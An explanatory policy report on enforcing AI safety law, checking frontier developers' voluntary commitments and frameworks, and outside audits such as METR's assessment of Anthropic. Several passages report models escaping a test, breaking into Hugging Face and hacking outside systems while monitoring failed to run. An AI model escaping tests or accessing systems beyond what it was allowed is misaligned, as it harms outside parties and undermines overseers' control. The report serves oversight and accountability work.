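California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its testing of dangerous models, seeking an injunction as well as penalties. Through an injunction, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which no official can do under SB 53 alone. The state would first have to persuade the court, and a final judgment could take years.

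### How much does a fine deter?

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of that company's annual revenue, or about 26 minutes of revenue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the same fine is 0.2%, so a fixed maximum takes the smallest share of revenue from the largest developers.

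The chance of detection matters as much as the amount. Suppose the $20 billion company could make an extra $60 million by skipping a required safety test and launching early. If it had a 5% chance of being caught and fined $600 million, its expected fine would be:

0.05 × $600 million = $30 million

A company that cared only about money would skip the test. If better inspections raised the chance of a fine to 20%, the expected fine would be $120 million and the company would run the test. Without better inspections, the EU would have to raise the fine to $2.4 billion, or 12% of revenue, to have the same effect.

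With a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, skipping the test would save the company money even if the state caught it every time, unless the state proved more than 60 separate violations. The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which might cost far more than a small fine. It also assumes the Commission would impose the maximum, although the Act requires it to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

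Regulators may be missing many incidents. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. Bot Mutiny notes that the Commission's Scientific Panel has also raised concerns that many incidents go unreported.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that the Act might not require companies to report similar incidents in future. If regulators fine companies that disclose incidents and rarely catch those that hide them, developers also have a reason not to report. Lower fines for prompt disclosure and protected channels for whistleblowers could help.

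### Do regulators have the staff and expertise?

The EU's extensive powers will achieve little if too few people can use them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit responsible for the most capable models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even more limited. It cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. AI agents, which act with little human supervision, will add to the work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that overseeing them requires deep technical expertise and expensive institutions that governments struggle to provide.

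Supporters of the Act can reply that the Commission need not employ every expert it needs. It can call on a panel of 60 independent specialists, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and appoint others for particular evaluations. However, it must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. This protects independence but may rule out some of the people with the most experience of testing frontier models.

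The effects of a staff shortage depend on whether developers can sell a model while regulators review it. Under the AI Act, a model can stay on sale while an understaffed office investigates, but under the MONITOR Act the developer would have to wait, and would probably press Congress to hire more regulators or weaken the law.

Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, the closest precedent for EU enforcement. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining its powers, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the investigations still made platforms take their duties more seriously. The Commission had a larger and more experienced team for that work than the AI Office has now.

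### Do the rules slow useful work?

Opponents of regulation point to the harm from delaying beneficial models and to the time engineers spend answering information requests instead of building useful products. Christoph, who favours active enforcement, concedes that it could produce paperwork without useful safety information. A laboratory that doesn't know whether the AI Act covers its experiments may also abandon harmless ones.

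Lawmakers have tried to limit these drawbacks. California and New York reserve their main duties for companies with large revenues, and the AI Act exempts research partly to protect scientific freedom, according to its preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that Europe needs clearer rules and fines that deter irresponsible companies rather than a ban on research.

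The companies may welcome some delay. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. A company that waits alone may lose customers to its rivals, and a rule that binds all of them would remove much of that disadvantage. But the rule would not bind developers beyond the government's reach, and executives who support a slowdown in principle may still oppose a law that gives officials control over it.

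How much regulators delay useful work also depends on what they require. Cutting off internet access during a dangerous hacking test might delay one experiment by a few days, while a general approval requirement could hold up every advanced model for months. The EU's powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how much useful work they have delayed or harm they have prevented.

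## How far can published information show that promises are kept?

In the United States, much of what governments have obtained from frontier developers so far is promises. Outsiders usually have to judge these promises by the documents that companies choose to publish. These documents can show that a company named an auditor or released a policy on time, but they can seldom show that the company's safeguards work.

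### What makes a commitment checkable

Suppose the company whose model can attack networks promises to "take cybersecurity seriously". Nobody could prove that it broke this promise, because almost any conduct would fit it. The company could instead promise that its head of security will commission an outside test of the model's hacking ability before any customer gets access, and will publish the tester's name and a summary of the results on the day of release.

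The second promise specifies who must act, so the head of security can't later assume that the job belonged to the research team. It also defines the act, sets a deadline and produces evidence that outsiders can see. But it has no rule for changing the promise, so the company could remove the test from the page a week before the release and still comply with the new version. A good rule would require the company to announce any change in advance, give its reasons and leave the old version online.

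Outsiders can observe the deadline in this example, which is the first customer's access. Other deadlines are harder to observe. For example, a developer might promise to add safeguards before any of its models reaches a critical level of ability, but the developer also runs the tests that determine whether a model has reached that level.

Setting a calendar date for a promise avoids this problem. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order on AI that gave federal agencies several tasks, three of them due on 11 March 2026. One required the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. In April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the agencies had not completed or publicly announced any of the three. Journalists could notice this without inside access because the order and its deadlines were public.

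Outsiders can't check whether a promise is kept if they have never read it. In August 2026, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary arrangement that lets the government review frontier models. The administration doesn't plan to publish the arrangement's terms, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). If a company ignored the arrangement completely, only the government and the other participants could know.

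### The four layers of the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public, so it is a better test of what outsiders can learn. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

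Each company agreed to four "layers" of controls and audits. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

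An outsider can read a company's description of its controls, but may not find out that they were switched off. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring AI systems it used internally. After the Hugging Face break-in, it acknowledged that its tools for monitoring its models' reasoning had not run on the evaluations involved. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A year without reported incidents could therefore mean that a company's controls work or that nobody has noticed them failing.

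The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls are working and makes sure problems get fixed. A company can easily show that such a team exists by naming its leader, but it is much harder to see whether managers listen to the team. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That information came from reporters rather than from anything OpenAI had chosen to publish.

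In the third layer, an independent "auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls. Outsiders could learn this party's name and read anything it publishes. But the term covers both a firm that inspects internal records for months and one that spends a week testing a finished model, so outsiders can learn little from the name alone about what the assessor saw.

The last layer is an independent board committee, which receives reports from everyone else and ensures the company fixes problems. The members' names are usually public, but the reports they receive are not. People may also disagree about who counts as independent. OpenAI could cite its existing Safety and Security Committee as independent, for example, but critics could reply that most of the Foundation's directors also serve on the company's board.

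### What the December timetable adds

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the six companies agreed to five dated steps at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. The White House published the list that evening, and Stan (2026) reproduces it in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The first two columns of the table below summarise the timetable, and the others cover what it would reveal.

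| Deadline | Step | What an outsider could confirm | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the company says it has a team, and perhaps who leads it | Its staff, its access to unreleased models and its power to stop anything |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if either side announces it | What the contract lets the auditor inspect and publish |
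| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The document and the dates in it | Whether the planned controls suit the risks |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, if the company publishes them | Whether staff follow them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | That the company says the meeting took place | What the committee read, asked and decided |

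Companies have to announce only the roadmap. They could take the other four steps without telling the public, so an outsider who heard nothing would not know whether a company had missed the deadline or met it without saying so.

The timetable also sets no deadline for finishing or publishing an audit, although each company should hire an auditor by the end of December. Even if all six companies meet every deadline, the public may still have no audit findings by February 2027.

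Nobody can compel the companies to do more. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments and face no clear penalty for failing. Faisal adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls should monitor, and that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Unless the Forum or the White House publishes these communications, outsiders will have to rely on the six companies' separate announcements.

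The dates are still an improvement. Before December, a company that had done nothing could say it was working on all four layers. From January, journalists can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be worth reporting.

### Rewriting a vague promise

The accord's second layer commits companies to "empower an internal team". AI companies' 2023 commitments under President Biden included a very similar promise, "empowering trust and safety teams". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked this promise in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They looked for public evidence that a company had such a team and had given it adequate resources or authority. They found enough evidence for only two of 16 companies, Google and Inflection.

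A checkable version of the 2026 promise might read:

> By 31 January 2027, the chief executive will publish the name of the person who leads the model safety team, the number of full-time staff, and the written rule that lets the team halt a training run or a release. Every three months from April 2027, the team's leader will publish how many safety controls the team tested, how many failed, and how many of those failures were still not fixed after 30 days. The company will announce any change to this commitment 30 days in advance, with its reasons, and will keep earlier versions online.

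An outsider could tell on 1 February whether the company had kept the first part of its promise. The quarterly figures would be harder to interpret. A team could test 200 trivial controls and report that 198 passed, or managers could discourage staff from recording failures. Someone with access to the company's records would have to check for both problems. The company could reasonably withhold the details of an unrepaired weakness, because they might help an attacker, but the number of weaknesses would reveal very little.

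Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to each kind of company, since a promise to protect a model's weights makes little sense for a firm that mostly uses other companies' models. They suggest that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, for example six months after making it.

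### How companies scored on earlier promises

The 2023 commitments covered eight topics, from testing models for dangerous abilities to marking AI-generated images. The White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, using only information the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

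The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple signed only in July 2024, at least ten months after the others. The study covered five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord: OpenAI, Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Meta (67%) and Nvidia (50%).

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes imply 17%.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing safety information with the government, because they had agreed to let a US government institute test their models directly. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, information they would also give potential customers.

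A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't show that the company broke its promise. A company might guard its weights well but keep its methods secret to avoid helping thieves. Except for one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish their evidence. But each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

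High scores can mislead too. The average score for marking AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because companies with no models that generate them automatically got full marks. Among the eight companies with such models, the average was 84%. Meta earned the child-protection point by partnering with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the goal, because the commitment never defined what protecting children required.

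The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. Measuring the effect of a promise would require knowing what each company would have done without it.

The commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit were easier to check in one respect, because they included a document due by a set date. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks that March. One was a draft from xAI, which promised a revised version within three months. Critics noticed in May that xAI had missed this deadline,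 and the company published the finished framework in August. Counting frameworks does not measure their quality, but it did show which companies had none.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers disclose, not whether they keep their promises. It scores them on 100 indicators, covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed some indicators and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

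IBM had scored only 53% in the study of the White House commitments, including zero on model weight security. The two results are compatible, because a company can be very open about where its training data came from and publish nothing about how it protects its models from theft. A single ranking of "responsible" companies would hide this difference.

### What frameworks, system cards and risk reports leave out

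A safety framework describes what a company intends to do, so it can't show what happened in a particular case. It may require an internal group to review every dangerous model, but an outsider who reads it still doesn't know whether the group reviewed the latest one or whether its members disagreed.

A system card supplies some of the missing results, but usually too late for outside criticism to affect the release. The company also selects the tests and writes the summary, so readers can't tell what it left out.

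Risk reports come closest to explaining a decision, and outsiders can check the company's argument for going ahead for gaps. For example, they might notice that a company calls theft of its model unlikely without considering theft by its own employees. But they can't tell whether the report's evidence is complete, or whether managers chose the launch date first and asked for the argument afterwards.

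### Keeping a promise by changing it

A framework binds a company only as long as the company leaves it alone. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second one, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI models. It did not withdraw its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain, which considers the new document a watered-down version of the old one, points to four differences:

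| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of danger | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges thresholds and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group | The group has no assigned responsibility for this |
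| Models in internal use | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

OpenAI said it wrote the new framework to comply with the law, and it may well intend to keep following both. But SB 53 penalises a developer for breaching the framework it has adopted under the law, so a company has a good reason to include only what the law requires and make its more ambitious promises elsewhere. The law can therefore encourage companies to promise less, even though it is meant to make them keep their promises. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring frameworks to include certain minimum content, such as outside testing.

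The older framework has had some effect. When OpenAI's Astra model approached the critical level for hacking, the company paused part of its training and testing. But the framework contained no safeguards for models at that level. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached it, yet it then classified Astra as critical without having done so. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would adopt new safeguards, revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run, and in September Not For Private Gain reported that the revision had still not appeared. The framework was then 17 months old, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year.

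Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied the policy's stricter security standard to a model, it removed the requirement to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with access to the weights. The policy's public revision history lists the change, so outsiders could see that Anthropic had met an easier standard than the one it originally set.

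Version 3, published in February 2026, made a larger change. It dropped Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause training if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place for a more dangerous model, and it separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said it could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or other companies.

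These reasons are serious because a policy written in 2023 was bound to contain mistakes, and a company that could never correct them would either follow bad rules or write very vague ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar escape clause, which lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

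The original promises, however, were supposed to withstand competition. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are catching up, and if a company can drop it then, the public learns little from it about how the company will behave. Version 3 contains a weaker promise, but it also commits Anthropic to regular risk reports, which give the public more information about whether Anthropic keeps that promise.

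### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as its first model with a "high" level of hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against such a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. The group said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, which had been in force for about a month.

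OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods, and that its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the breach only as a claim made by some people.

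The two sides largely agreed about what OpenAI had done but disagreed about what one passage meant. If the passage had been clearer, any reader could have settled that disagreement from public documents. But checking OpenAI's claim about the model's autonomy would require access to the model and the test records. Ambiguity also tends to favour the company, which wrote the text and interprets it first, unless a regulator or court is willing to impose another reading.

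### Can disclosure create justified trust?

Trust is justified when the evidence for a claim would probably look different if the claim were false. A company's own statement that it kept a promise often fails this test, because a company that broke the promise can publish the same statement.

Suppose 70% of companies that promise a certain safety test actually run it, and all of those announce that they did. If 90% of the companies that skipped the test make the same announcement, the probability that a company making it is telling the truth is:

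0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.72

An outsider should have put the probability that the promise was kept at 70% before reading the announcement, so the announcement adds almost nothing. But if the risk of exposure meant that only 10% of those that broke the promise lied about it, the probability would rise to about 96%. The same announcement would then be stronger evidence, because auditors, whistleblowers or penalties had made lying dangerous.

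Disclosure can make outsiders worse informed. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. A reader who sees four layers of controls in a signed accord may assume that someone has checked them. The accord encourages this assumption because its signatories declared that the layers would give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

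Promises are still worth publishing because they help people expose failures, though they are much less useful for proving success. Not For Private Gain could compare OpenAI's two frameworks line by line only because both were public. An employee who sees the company skip a test can point to the sentence that required it, and under SB 53, California's attorney general can too.

Scorecards can also put pressure on companies. Wang and colleagues describe research by Kogen (2024) on an index that has ranked technology and telecommunications companies since 2015 on how well they respect users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. The index strengthened campaigners' position by giving them clear, newsworthy information that they could adapt to their own purposes. It did this even though its researchers, like those who score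 AI companies, could see little of what happened inside the firms.

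## How does an outside audit check a company's claims?

An outside auditor examines a company's private records, tests its systems, questions its staff and publishes a conclusion, so that people can rely on evidence they cannot see themselves. Companies already open their accounts to financial auditors, and Brundage and colleagues point out that they also share secrets with potential buyers and with security firms they hire to break into their networks. Frontier AI has no established practice of this kind yet. Developers that let assessors in usually do so under individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence what the assessors examine, when, and what they publish.

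Suppose the company whose model can attack networks claims that from January to June, no model above its hacking threshold ran without the safeguards promised in its framework. Outsiders could not tell from published documents whether this is true, because most of the evidence is in the company's computing records.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor first settles what the claim means. "Ran" could cover only use by customers, or also tests and use by employees. "Model" could include or exclude the unfinished versions that a company saves during training. The auditor and the company must also agree whether the date that counts is when a model gains a dangerous ability or when a test reveals it, which may be weeks later. They also need to agree on one version of the framework, or the company could make its claim true by shortening the list of safeguards in May.

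Auditors then need criteria for judging the evidence. If a filter crashed for ten minutes, the claim that it always runs would be literally false, but an auditor might treat the lapse as minor if nobody used the model in that time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They also want auditors to compare the safeguards with the law and industry best practice, because a company can faithfully apply safeguards that are too weak.

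To check this claim, the auditor needs access to test results, records of what ran on the company's computers, the settings of each safeguard, notes of any exceptions that managers approved, and engineers who can speak freely. The company has good reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) describes its six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, according to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key to some public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

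For the most secret material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it at the company's offices, or having an AI system summarise it for them. The company and the auditors should also agree on publication rights before anyone knows whether the findings will embarrass the company.

An auditor gathering evidence has to look for what the company left out. If the company supplies a list of its dangerous models, the auditor can compare it with the records of large computing jobs and ask about any job that doesn't match anything on the list. The auditor can also ask engineers, who may remember an urgent experiment that nobody registered.

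The auditor may not have time to inspect every job. Suppose the records show 10,000 jobs that used dangerous models, and the auditor picks 300 at random and finds the safeguards switched on in all of them. If 1% of the 10,000 jobs had lacked safeguards, the chance of such a clean sample would be about:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 100 jobs lacked safeguards, but not that none did. If exactly one job was unprotected, the sample had only a 3% chance of including it. One job can be enough to cause serious harm, so the auditor would need a way to check all 10,000 automatically.

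The auditor should also try to prove the claim wrong, for example by trying to start a dangerous model with its safeguards off, or by repeating the hacking test on a model that the company placed just below the threshold. If a better test puts that model above the threshold, the claim may be false even though every record is accurate.

Honest companies need these checks too. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous material. During those months, Anthropic could have sincerely claimed that the safeguard was working.

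Before publication, the company reads the auditor's draft and points out factual errors, such as mistaking a planned shutdown for a failure. But the company could use this stage to argue the auditor out of a sound conclusion, so Brundage and colleagues want rules that separate factual corrections from pressure. Publishing both the original and revised reviews is another protection. METR (2026) did this with its review of what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded about AI automating research. The original review found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR added an appendix explaining how the updated review differed.

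The final report should give the audit's scope, reasoning, conclusions and level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could receive a shortened or redacted version, while the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators receive the whole report.

An audit's conclusion also needs an expiry date. Most readers want to know whether the safeguards work now, and a finding about January to June covers only those months. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Auditors could review slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes decisions, at regular intervals. A new model or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software could monitor settings that change from day to day.

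### Auditing a model and auditing a company

Many outside assessments have examined a single model shortly before release. Such a test might show that the finished model refuses to attack a hospital's network, but not whether another team had run an earlier version without filters or whether a manager had approved an exception. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one isolated part. They want auditors to consider software, computing hardware and governance together, including models the company uses only internally.

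Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as how staff respond to worrying behaviour, and concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing does not depend on that interest.

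Auditors still need to test individual models to learn which ones are dangerous and therefore needed safeguards. A single audit cannot cover everything well, so Brundage and colleagues would let individual audits specialise, as long as together they cover the whole company.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know whether it was a short test or a deep investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that could expose deliberate deception. The table shows what each level might involve for the claim about safeguards.

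| Level | Access the auditor might need | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The models that the company names, documents about their safeguards, and some private test results | The list of models is complete and the company's information is accurate | The named models had the promised safeguards when the auditor tested them |
| AAL-2 | Computing records, internal decisions and interviews across the company | Nobody has falsified the main records | The company's procedures are sound, and a broad search found no unprotected model |
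| AAL-3 | All relevant systems and processes, with independent ways to check important records | The company has not organised an elaborate deception | A dangerous model is very unlikely to have run unprotected, even if a few employees tried to hide it |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that the company cannot secretly bypass | Nothing that could plausibly reverse the conclusion | No such model ran, and the company could not have hidden one |

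The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for a company that is honest but disorganised. If a research team forgot to register a dangerous model, an AAL-1 auditor would probably never hear of it, but an AAL-2 auditor could find it in the computing records. If the team had deleted those records, the AAL-2 auditor might miss it too.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They want frontier developers in general to begin at that level, and the leading ones to aim for AAL-2 soon. For AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, they called for research and early trials.

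An assurance level describes how certain an audit's findings are, not how safe the company is. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company had broken its promise, and a very careful company might have little established about it if the audit is only AAL-1.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest recent example of an outside assessment. It addressed how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If AI systems help to build their successors, a company may have less time to develop safeguards between models.

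METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff conducted about 15 interviews with employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

The data would have been almost impossible to obtain from outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this data, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used at different stages of training, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

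METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate may not hold for open-ended work, where a model can improve more slowly than on tasks with clear instructions and right answers.

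Part of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

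METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain too. It thought that factors such as more staff, more computing power or better ideas from people had probably also contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared the evidence with what Anthropic had told the public. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

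The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

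The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so the company was not simply lying. But someone who read only the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to two. This kind of comparison is one of the main things an auditor can do that an outside reader cannot.

The review also shows how quickly a finding can become outdated. METR published its conclusion about the July models just over 16 weeks after the date it covered, and by then it had already published a separate evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Its finding that the July models posed little catastrophic risk therefore did not automatically apply to the models Anthropic had in November.

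### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

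Under an approach to transparency it set out in October, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. The assessment includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because evidence about which methods make AI research faster would help competitors, and publishing it could speed up the race that worries safety researchers. But the evidence that best explains why progress is accelerating is also likely to be the most valuable to rivals, so a company can withhold the strongest evidence of a danger from readers without intending to hide the danger.

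Anthropic also had commercial interests at stake, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Readers cannot tell from the published text whether Anthropic chose its redactions to please investors.

### What evaluators can see and publish

On 15 October, about two months after the assessment began, Anthropic announced new terms for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company compared METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Six METR employees have Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have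 less access and more limited rights to publish.

The lack of a veto is an improvement on earlier arrangements. Anthropic could have blocked publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which three METR researchers based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions. The review was published without redactions, unlike the much deeper November assessment. Evaluators who see little confidential information give a company little to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of the company's openness.

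OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November the company announced pilot agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each one:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
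- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and reward.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit, although it will publish some findings. The other three have a clearer public role, but their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman promised. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares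 three of the arrangements.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six employees. The assessment published in November took eleven weeks | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December | Six employees for four months |
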